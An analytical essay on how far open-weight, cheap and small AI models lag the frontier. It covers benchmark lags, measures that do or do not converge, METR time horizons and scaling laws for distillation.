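The lag also depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Raschka's figures for earlier models all use the release date: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. These figures show no steady trend, and they are lower than an average over all days would be because an open model's lag is smallest on its release date.

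A short series of such figures can easily suggest a trend. Dborin's *Prediction*, whose title gives 3 December 2026 as the date for a frontier-level open model, examines a popular chart of the open-model lag. That happens to be the same date on which Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about open models, which Mozilla supports. It used METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

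### Hacking and other particular skills

The gap differs between skills, which averages don't show. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity. Open models were also about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

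AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own hacking tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed like a Claude model from February on short tasks and like one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag had shortened by July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag has broadly held since then. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months later, in November.

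A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. In another Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that users hadn't yet received. Each attack cost about $1,000. For someone defending a computer network, the lag mainly provides time to prepare, and the open model's absolute capability matters more than its rank.

### Public and private tests

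Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the questions in a public benchmark, but this is harder when the questions are secret. In 2026, independent researchers therefore compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed a threshold to when the first open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

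Across the roughly 110 measurements, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, then grew on both groups of tests. The two groups share no benchmarks, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain the trend.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that developers of open models tune them to known benchmarks or fail to remove benchmark questions from their training data, but other factors could contribute. The private tests cover different skills, and include all three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. Some of the private tests are also not fully secret. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath,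 which could have helped closed models reach its thresholds early. The gap measured on private tests may therefore be somewhat too long, and the one measured on public tests is probably too short. A cleaner experiment would use a single benchmark and keep a random half of its questions secret.

Longtime observers also tend to give longer lags than the public indexes do. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6 to 18 months behind closed ones throughout their history. Epoch AI points out that the best closed models are sometimes not publicly available. This makes every measured lag too short.

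Open models' lag was about 1.8 times as long on private tests as on public ones. Nobody has published the same comparison for models that fit on a gaming card. If the same ratio applied to these small models, Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months would become 11 to 22. The ratio for small models could be higher, given Epoch AI's warning about how developers optimise them, but this is a guess.

Several strong open models have appeared since that study, so its finding that the lag has grown since January 2025 also needs an update. In Epoch AI's September data, the lag in months rose and then partly fell. On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 was one month and 3 points behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was almost seven months and 4 points behind in November 2025, and Kimi K3 was a little over four months and 5 points behind in July 2026.

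### Cheap models from the leading companies

Users who don't need to download a model can buy access to a cheap one from OpenAI, Google or Meta. These companies don't disclose the models' sizes, so "small" here means only that they are cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in one low price band were approaching the best score on MMLU-Pro by 2025. OpenAI's cheaper models show a less regular pattern on the ECI, which, unlike MMLU-Pro, has no fixed maximum score.

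| Model | Released | ECI | Lag in months | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 126.9 | 3 | 3.1 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 146.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 145.9 | 4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 149.3 | 7 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 156.2 | 5 | 6.3 |

In April 2025 OpenAI released o4-mini on the same day as o3, and the cheaper o4-mini scored nearly as well. Within a year the gap had grown to seven months and 9 points, and then Luna closed part of it. Luna also replaced GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in March, which had been eleven months and 12 points behind. Google's low-cost Flash models also fell further behind the frontier, from one month with Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 to five months with Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026.

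By mid-2026, the best cheap closed models and the best open-weight models were both about five months behind the frontier, while small downloadable models were about twelve months behind. A buyer who only wants a low price can therefore get a model about seven months closer to the frontier than one who needs to run it on their own graphics card.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's record score was 18 points above Luna's, although Luna was four months old by then. On Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index, Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 that month and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Meta's larger model, Muse Wonder, cost about fifty times as much per task as Ember and scored 44, still 21 points below Fable 5.2.

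### Which gaps are widening

| Models compared with the frontier | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on a gaming card, on the ECI | No clear trend | Wider than in 2024, steady since mid-2025 |
| Small models on LM Arena, to August 2025 | Shrinking | Shrinking |
| Open-weight models on the ECI | Longer than in January 2025, shorter than in late 2025 | Slightly wider |
| Open-weight models on 17 benchmarks | Growing from January 2025 | Not measured |
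| Open-weight models in AISI's hacking tests | Shorter by July 2026 than in 2025, then about the same | Not measured |
| OpenAI's cheaper models on the ECI | Growing until March 2026, then shorter | Growing until March 2026, then narrower |

The widening score gap for small models is the clearest of these changes, and the frontier's acceleration is enough to explain it. None of the ECI series shows the score gap shrinking steadily, although it should if the convergence argument is right. But only the 17-benchmark study found the lag growing over a long period, and newer open models have since reversed some of that growth. The data on small models is also the most limited, consisting of one study from 2025 and a handful of ECI scores, the latest from April 2026, before the frontier's most recent jump.

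## How the choice of measure decides the answer

The same test results can show small models catching up when measured in one unit and falling further behind in another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to *Meek Models*, works out which measures must show the gap closing in the long run and which must show it lasting. In this section, a "small" model is one trained on a fixed budget, except where a parameter count is given.

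### One pair of models, several gaps

Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, a better model manages 99.9%, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. On ten-step tasks they succeed 90.4% and 99.0% of the time (0.99¹⁰ and 0.999¹⁰), a gap of 8.6 percentage points. If both then cut their error rates per step tenfold, they succeed 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 0.9 points.

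A user who wants to hand over longer tasks would measure something else. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of 50%, the improvement raises the number of steps the weaker model can manage from 69 to 693, and the better model's from 693 to 6,931. The better model's lead grows from 624 steps to 6,238.

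| Measure | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 10-step tasks | 90.4% and 99.0% | 99.0% and 99.9% | 8.6 points, then 0.9 |
| Success on 1,000-step tasks | under 0.01% and 36.8% | 36.8% and 90.5% | 36.8 points, then 53.7 |
| Nines of reliability per step | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1, then 1 |
| Steps finished half the time | 69 and 693 | 693 and 6,931 | 624, then 6,238 |

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. On that scale the gap doesn't change. On 1,000-step tasks it widens, even though success is capped at 100%, because the weaker model starts out failing almost every time. Another tenfold cut in both models' errors would narrow the gap to 8.5 percentage points.

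Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the code after every few hours' worth of work, wants fewer faults in each batch, and will notice less and less difference between a frontier model and a cheap one. The second wants to delegate the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate and will keep finding the frontier model better.

### Meek and mighty measures

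Write P(C) for the score that a model reaches with effective compute C. Fogelson and colleagues assume that P is smooth and never falls as compute rises, since a developer can always discard a new model that turns out worse. The frontier developer's compute grows by a factor b each year, and the fixed-budget developer's by a smaller factor a. A measure is "meek" if the gap

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

shrinks to zero as the years t go by, whatever the starting compute and the two growth rates. Otherwise it is "mighty". The gap on a mighty measure may grow forever or settle at a constant.

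Every measure with a ceiling is meek. If M is the lowest ceiling on the score, a model's score approaches M as its compute grows without limit. The fixed-budget developer's compute grows more slowly than the frontier's, but it also grows without limit, so the developer's score approaches M too. The frontier's score can't pass M, so the gap between the two scores is never larger than the distance from the fixed-budget score to M, which shrinks to zero.

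The proof assumes that both developers are on the same curve. Limiting a model's number of parameters may put it on a curve with a lower ceiling, so a gap could last even on a test scored out of 100.

On a measure without a ceiling, the gap between the frontier and a fixed budget closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. This leaves aside measures that speed up and slow down forever. *Meek Models* has compute growing 14-fold a year at the frontier and 3.92-fold a year for the fixed budget, so the natural logarithm of compute rises by 2.64 and 1.37 a year respectively. On a measure that tracks log C, the gap therefore widens by 1.27 every year. But the ratio of the two logarithms approaches 2.64 / 1.37, or about 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so on a measure that tracks log log C, the frontier's lead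 settles at about 0.66.

Hardly any useful measure falls into that last group. When compute rises a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, log log C rises only from 3.83 to 4.09. Progress slower than that would be very hard to detect, so in practice it is usually enough to ask whether a measure has a ceiling.

### Accuracy, nines and the ECI

Benchmark accuracy is meek because it stops at 100%, but Fogelson and colleagues show that it may be a transformation of a mighty measure. Suppose a model's loss above the floor is L and an answer is T tokens long. The chance of getting one token right is about e^(−L), and the chance of getting the whole answer right is about e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate is roughly LT, so halving it means halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the training compute. The number of nines in the accuracy (99.9% has three) rises in proportion to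 the logarithm of training compute and has no ceiling.

This lead would build up slowly. Each additional nine takes about 3 million times as much compute. At the growth rates in *Meek Models*, the frontier would gain a nine about every six years and the fixed-budget developer about every eleven, so the frontier would take about twelve years to get one nine ahead. These estimates are rough because the derivation treats tokens as independent and ignores reinforcement learning.

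It extends earlier work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on claims that large models suddenly acquire new abilities. They traced the apparent jumps to the metrics that other researchers had chosen, according to the Stanford research institute HAI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also rises roughly in proportion to log C, which makes it a mighty measure. A lasting gap on the ECI is therefore compatible with a shrinking gap in loss and doesn't refute the convergence argument. Small models have also done better than would be expected on a fixed budget. The frontier is rising 14 points a year, so a developer on a fixed budget should gain about 8 points and fall another 6 behind, but the models that fit on a gaming card have stayed roughly 13 points behind since mid-2025. Their developers can spend more on training each year and distil larger models, and the theorem doesn't account for either of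 these.

A safety score can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of test tasks and its successor on only 0.5%, but the successor is capable enough to do three times as much damage each time. The expected harm has risen by half even though the misbehaviour rate has halved. Fogelson and colleagues point out that harm, unlike the misbehaviour rate, may have no upper limit.

### Ratings and wins

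In games, researchers usually convert results into Elo ratings. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength is defined so that a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x / (x + y). In Hex, Connect Four and several other games, Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so strength grows as a power of compute.

Suppose a human player has strength 1, a cheap program 10 and a frontier program 100. The cheap program beats the human in 90.9% of games, and the frontier program does so in 99.0%. Later the cheap program reaches strength 100 and the frontier program 10,000, and they beat the same human in 99.0% and 99.99% of games. The gap between their win rates against the human has narrowed from 8.1 percentage points to 1.0, but the frontier program's win rate against the cheap one has risen from 90.9% to 99.0%.

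In chess, for example, it once took a special computer to beat the world champion, and now any cheap smartphone can do it. A stronger program no longer helps someone who only wants to beat a grandmaster, but it still helps in a tournament against other programs. In some games, ratings can level off because draws and perfect play limit them.

### Do step errors explain task length?

When errors are rare, Sinha and colleagues' formula reduces to H ≈ −ln(s) / ε, where H is the length of task a model can finish with probability s, and ε is the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the task length. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, task length rises as a power of compute.

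Sinha and colleagues tested how long models stay accurate on a task that needs almost no knowledge. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters got the first turn right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, so size improved reliability as well as knowledge. Even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

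In another experiment, models were allowed to reason and had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, those results would correspond to step accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948%, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models.

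But accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because it contained the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted more errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors afterwards. Larger models handled longer text better but were no better at handling planted mistakes. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes, including in small models.

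METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. In that case, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the horizon for 80% success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be four to six times as long.

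Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish this either. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, so the average risk appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such a mixture among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

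Zhao's own experiments suggest the opposite of Ord's conclusion. Two open reasoning models made more mistakes on the first steps of an exercise when it was twice as long, even though those steps were identical in both versions. Much of the increase came from the longer lists in the prompt.

These findings cast more doubt on the exact figures of 69 and 693 steps than on the classification. Suppose the chance of error rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken. A tenfold cut in errors then lengthens the feasible task only about 3.2-fold, but the ratio between the two models is still constant and the gap in steps still grows. If agents can notice and repair their mistakes, they get further than the formula predicts. The number of steps in a task can also vary, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

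### A measure without a ceiling, on a test with one

An unbounded measure still needs tasks long enough to test the models. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes METR's task collection as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide could easily hide a real difference between two frontier models.

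METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

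Equal multiples of task length aren't equal gains, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it. By Cotra's figures, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a gain larger than the entire earlier horizon. Few people would accept that the step was such a large advance, so a large gap in hours is poor evidence of an equally large gap in usefulness.

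### The projection from METR's data

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a projection to 2040. The frontier model's horizon starts at one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and doubles every seven months. A second developer has GPT-4's training budget and never raises it. They estimate that compute grows 11.4-fold a year at the frontier and 3.8-fold on the fixed budget. The second developer's horizon therefore has an exponential growth rate ln 3.8 / ln 11.4, or 0.55, times the frontier's, and doubles every 13 months.

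| Date | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Gap in success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 0 |
| September 2026 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 34 points |
| March 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 26 points |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 3 points |

The last two columns come from the same curve. By 2033 the frontier model's horizon is more than 200 times as long as the small model's, yet the two are nearly equal on one-hour tasks. The gap between them peaks later and at a higher level on longer tasks. It peaks at about 10 points in early 2025 on four-minute tasks, and at about 47 points around the start of 2028 on four-hour tasks.

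Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts, and the frontier has already passed them. When Opus 4.6 came out, the projected frontier was a little over 3 hours, below the 95% interval for that model.

If task length depended only on loss, doubling it would take 90 times the compute, or about 22 months at 11.4-fold growth a year. METR's doubling time is seven months, so something other than falling loss must have lengthened the tasks models can complete. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. How much of its effect a developer on a fixed budget could reproduce is unknown, so the 13-month figure for that developer's task horizon is the least reliable number in the projection.

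### How long is the long run?

The theorem does not establish when the gap will close. A gap that eventually closes can first widen for years, as it does on one-hour tasks until 2026, and a regulator or a firm may care only about those years.

Slower sharing of progress delays convergence much more than the theorem's wording suggests. If outsiders get half of the doublings in algorithmic progress, the gap on one-hour tasks in 2033 is 19 points instead of 3. Algorithms that help large runs more than small ones have a similar effect, because they raise the frontier's growth rate. Neither factor changes which measures are meek, as long as the fixed-budget developer keeps improving at some steady rate.

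Even on measures that favour frontier models, a lasting lead depends on revenue. Frontier spending can keep growing exponentially only if customers pay enough for the results. If revenue stopped justifying larger training runs, the difference in compute might shrink, and a lasting lead would no longer follow. The theorem still applies if compute grows as a power of time, say t³ against t², but much slower growth could change the outcome on unbounded measures.

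A measure can also respond more to one kind of compute than to another. METR's time horizon rises strongly with training compute, but using more compute on each answer has so far brought sharply diminishing returns.

### Thresholds, leads and rank

Some capabilities matter mainly once a model crosses a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues' examples are reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through part of a biological weapons project. If the frontier developer reaches such a threshold T years after the two developers had equal models, the fixed-budget developer reaches it after T / 0.55 years. If the first takes three years, the second takes about five and a half. Limiting a rival's access to chips would then cause a temporary delay of some years, which could still be worthwhile.

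The delay is longer for thresholds that the frontier reaches later. It is two and a half years in this example and would be about eight for an ability that took the frontier ten years to reach. A government that assumes a fixed warning time, based on how quickly earlier abilities spread, would underestimate the delay if small developers were limited to a fixed budget, and overestimate it if they could distil the frontier model soon after its release.

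The same skill can be judged against a threshold for one purpose and against a rival's skill for another. Exploiting a known fault in an old browser requires only a fixed level of skill. But when a network's owner uses a frontier model to find and repair faults, an attacker's chances of breaking in depend on both sides' abilities. Attack and defence may also need different skills, so a model that improves bug-finding may not help both equally. The number of targets an attacker can handle and the speed of each attack have no obvious upper limit.

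In some contests only rank matters, as with the government contract that a frontier developer can win every year with a tiny lead. The theorem does not cover such prizes, because they depend on several developers' compute and the theorem describes each model's score separately. When two scores are close enough for chance to change their order, the frontier developer's advantage shrinks, and the winner depends on probabilities like those in the chess example.

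For companies that fund frontier models, the difference determines whether their spending brings lasting revenue. A lead on a bounded task, such as reading invoices correctly, earns extra revenue only until cheap models also approach 100% accuracy. A lead in the length or difficulty of projects a model can finish could keep earning extra revenue, as long as customers have longer or harder projects to hand over and will pay more for them.

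## How much a large model can pass on by distillation

Small downloadable models have kept closer to the frontier than a fixed training budget would predict, and distillation is one likely reason. A developer who distils a large model, by training a small one on its outputs, gets some of the benefit of a training run that somebody else paid for. The amount of benefit depends on the method, the kind of ability and the size of the small model, and increasingly on whether the large model's owner can prevent distillation. In this section, "small" means having few parameters.

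### Probabilities, written answers and corrections

In ordinary training, a model reads some text and learns from the token that actually came next. If the text is "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", every other word counts as equally wrong. Distillation in its original form adds a teacher, which reads the same text and assigns a probability to every possible token, perhaps 60% to "mat", 25% to "sofa" and almost nothing to "of". Training then adjusts the student to match these probabilities. The loss at one position in the text is

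loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. From one sentence the student learns that a cat might well sit on a sofa, which it would otherwise have to pick up from many other sentences. That is one explanation of why distillation works, though Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers have not agreed on any.

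People who buy access to a closed model usually get its text but not its full probabilities. They can still have it answer thousands of questions, discard the wrong answers and fine-tune a student on the rest. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can train on that too.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Each token's score is ln p − ln q, where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. If the student gives a token 10%, the token scores +1.6 when the teacher gives it 50% and −2.3 when the teacher gives it 1%. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The student is thus corrected on mistakes it actually makes, which a set of polished solutions would not contain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)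 describes this as reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the teacher instead of from a check on the final answer. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a developer who owns the teacher or can download it.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured how well distillation from probabilities works. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web pages, using up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

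S = T + T^(−c₀) × [1 + (T / (d₁U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

S is the student's loss and T is the teacher's. U is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the remaining letters are positive constants.

The first term is the loss of a student that copies its teacher perfectly, and the rest is the penalty for copying imperfectly. The last bracket has the form of an ordinary scaling law, and it shrinks as the student has more parameters or trains on more text. The two factors before it depend on the teacher, and they grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The constant d₁ sets the ratio of T to U at which the student goes from being a better learner than its teacher to a worse one, and the penalty starts to follow a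 different power law.

A better teacher therefore lowers the first term, which is its own loss, but raises the penalty. In an invented example, the teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 while the penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the student's loss falls from 2.65 to 2.50. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.2 and the penalty rises to 0.35, the student's loss goes back up to 2.55. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it appeared in both the Apple experiments and earlier work. The teacher's size and training text affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so the gap is between the two models' abilities to learn, not simply their sizes. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

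Distillation saves compute only if a teacher already exists or will serve many students. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher always does better to use all the compute for ordinary training. When the teacher is available or shared, distillation gives a better student for the same compute, but only up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up. With unlimited text, only the number of parameters limits an ordinary model, and a distilled model reaches the same limit only if its teacher suits it.

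On this evidence, distillation makes a good small model cheaper to train but doesn't improve the best performance a model of that size can reach. In terms of the convergence argument, it gives a developer on a fixed budget more effective compute. That can still be very valuable, because small models need many trillions of tokens to get near their best performance by ordinary training, and few developers can afford that. Busbridge and colleagues cite better results from distillation in Google's Gemma and Gemini families and in Apple's own models, as well as one study in which it produced worse models.

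### From web text to reasoning

A law about average loss on web pages may not hold for reasoning, because two models with nearly the same loss can differ considerably in ability. The finding that ordinary training catches up with distillation also depends on both methods using the same kind of text. Long worked solutions with false starts and corrections are rare online, so a small model might see few of them however much web text it trains on. For reasoning, the realistic alternative to a teacher is reinforcement learning, which trains the small model on its own attempts.

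In January 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with training small models directly by reinforcement learning. To develop its large model, R1, it had the model write 16 answers to each question and trained it to favour those that scored above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this raised an early version's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's output. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these distilled models trained on about 800,000 examples and outperformed the small models that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports one such comparison, in which the distilled model averaged 71.55 and the other 58.45. The French company Mistral ran a similar test with a 24-billion-parameter model and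 found a much smaller difference, 60.71 against 58.91.

Neither company showed that its small model had reached a limit. A longer run of reinforcement learning might have closed the gap, as ordinary training eventually does on web text.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a limit in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 14,800 school and competition mathematics problems. Each trained model then taught untrained students of all five sizes, making 25 pairs. When teacher and student were the same size, the student's best score was within half a point of the score from direct reinforcement learning. Larger teachers helped only until they were about as large as the student. The half-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher,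 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one.

Bao and colleagues summarise the results in another fitted law:

student's error = 0.97 × Nₛ^(−0.30) × Nₜ^(0.27) × (teacher's error)^0.95

Nₛ and Nₜ are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters. A teacher larger than the student counts in the formula as one of the student's size. The two size terms then almost cancel, and the student makes about as many errors as a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. Under this law, a bigger frontier model would not improve a very small student.

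This agrees with the Apple result but is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 13-point advantage. The teachers differ greatly, since R1 is far larger than 14 billion parameters and wrote much longer solutions. DeepSeek's small models may also have had too little reinforcement learning for a fair comparison. Bao and colleagues ran each pair only once, with one family of models and one kind of problem. I would not extend their formula to a frontier teacher, but it casts doubt on whether a small model needs such a teacher for elementary mathematics.

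### Long reasoning and small students

Long traces may be a poor way to teach a small model. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions, which included second thoughts and checks, with short, direct ones. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with solutions from a teacher with 3 billion. Each model's score is its average over five mathematics tests.

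| Student (Qwen2.5) | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Training on long solutions lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's score by 7 points and raised the 32-billion-parameter student's by nearly 14. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics lost less, so Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher. Mixing one part of long solutions with four parts of short ones gave the 3-billion-parameter student a score of 45.9, better than either kind alone. However, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites a study in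 which even a little long material sharply reduced small students' performance. DeepSeek's students had about a hundred times as many examples as Li's, which may be why even the smallest of them learned something useful from long solutions.

On-policy distillation should suit small students better because they train on text they wrote themselves, but the capacity gap still appears. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest of several teachers was the least effective for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter model got its most useful corrections from a copy of itself that had seen a correct solution, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model could make better use of an outside teacher on a test of yes-or-no questions.

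Better training methods can shrink the gap, so some of what looks like a limit on small models is a fault in how they are trained. *SOD* (2026), a study of small agents that use tools, found that under the standard method a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When the researchers gave less weight to the steps on which the teacher's advice was unreliable, the larger teacher produced the better student.

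*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) shows one such fault in detail. The researchers distilled Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, into three smaller models, once with the teacher answering directly and once with it reasoning at length. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with the share of the teacher's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Direct answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
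| Teacher, 8 billion | 59.5% | 85.7% |
| Student, 4 billion | 54.9% (92%) | 65.1% (76%) |
| Student, 1.7 billion | 44.0% (74%) | 39.2% (46%) |
| Student, 0.6 billion | 32.8% (55%) | 29.4% (34%) |

Reasoning made the teacher much stronger, but the two smallest students scored lower when they learned from the teacher using reasoning than when they learned from it answering directly. The comparison is imperfect because the students' preparation and length of training also differed.

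Much of the trouble was that the small students stopped finishing their answers. Within ten training steps, the share of answers in which the smallest student finished its reasoning fell from 58% to 11%. Before distillation, only 4% of its endings had come after a correct answer, against 52% for the largest student. Training kept the endings that followed correct answers and removed most of the rest, so the smallest student had almost none left. The teacher did not provide new ones, because throughout a typical answer that ran to the length limit, it never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. The correct number often appeared early in the answer, but the student kept writing. Rewarding the student for finishing might recover some of those answers, though the study did not try this.

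### Style and ability

An older result made many researchers sceptical of distillation. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters liked their answers about as much as ChatGPT's. But tests of knowledge and programming showed little improvement except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

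Developers can now train a student on the teacher's full working, and in mathematics and programming they can discard solutions that fail a check. The students also start from much stronger base models. DeepSeek's gains were on tests with right and wrong answers, so a more persuasive style can't explain them.

Distillation can still teach a student its teacher's wording without the skill behind it. Li and colleagues found that the tokens that had changed most in a student's predictions were mainly words such as "wait" and "but". In R1, "wait" often introduces a real check of an earlier step, but a student can learn to write the word without learning to find the error.

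*Solving Without Stopping* also suggests that small students mostly become more reliable at what they could already do. Before distillation, the researchers measured the share of problems each student could solve at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. After distillation, the student's accuracy on a single attempt stayed below that share in all 27 combinations of student, method and test. Problems that a student had never solved before accounted for at most an eighth of its gain. The 4-billion-parameter student was a partial exception. On the hardest test, the share of problems it could solve at least once rose from 40% to 70%, so a somewhat larger student can learn to solve some new problems.

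### Following the teacher

Optimists can point out that distillation quickly turns each advance at the frontier into training material for small models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax harvested Claude's answers. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

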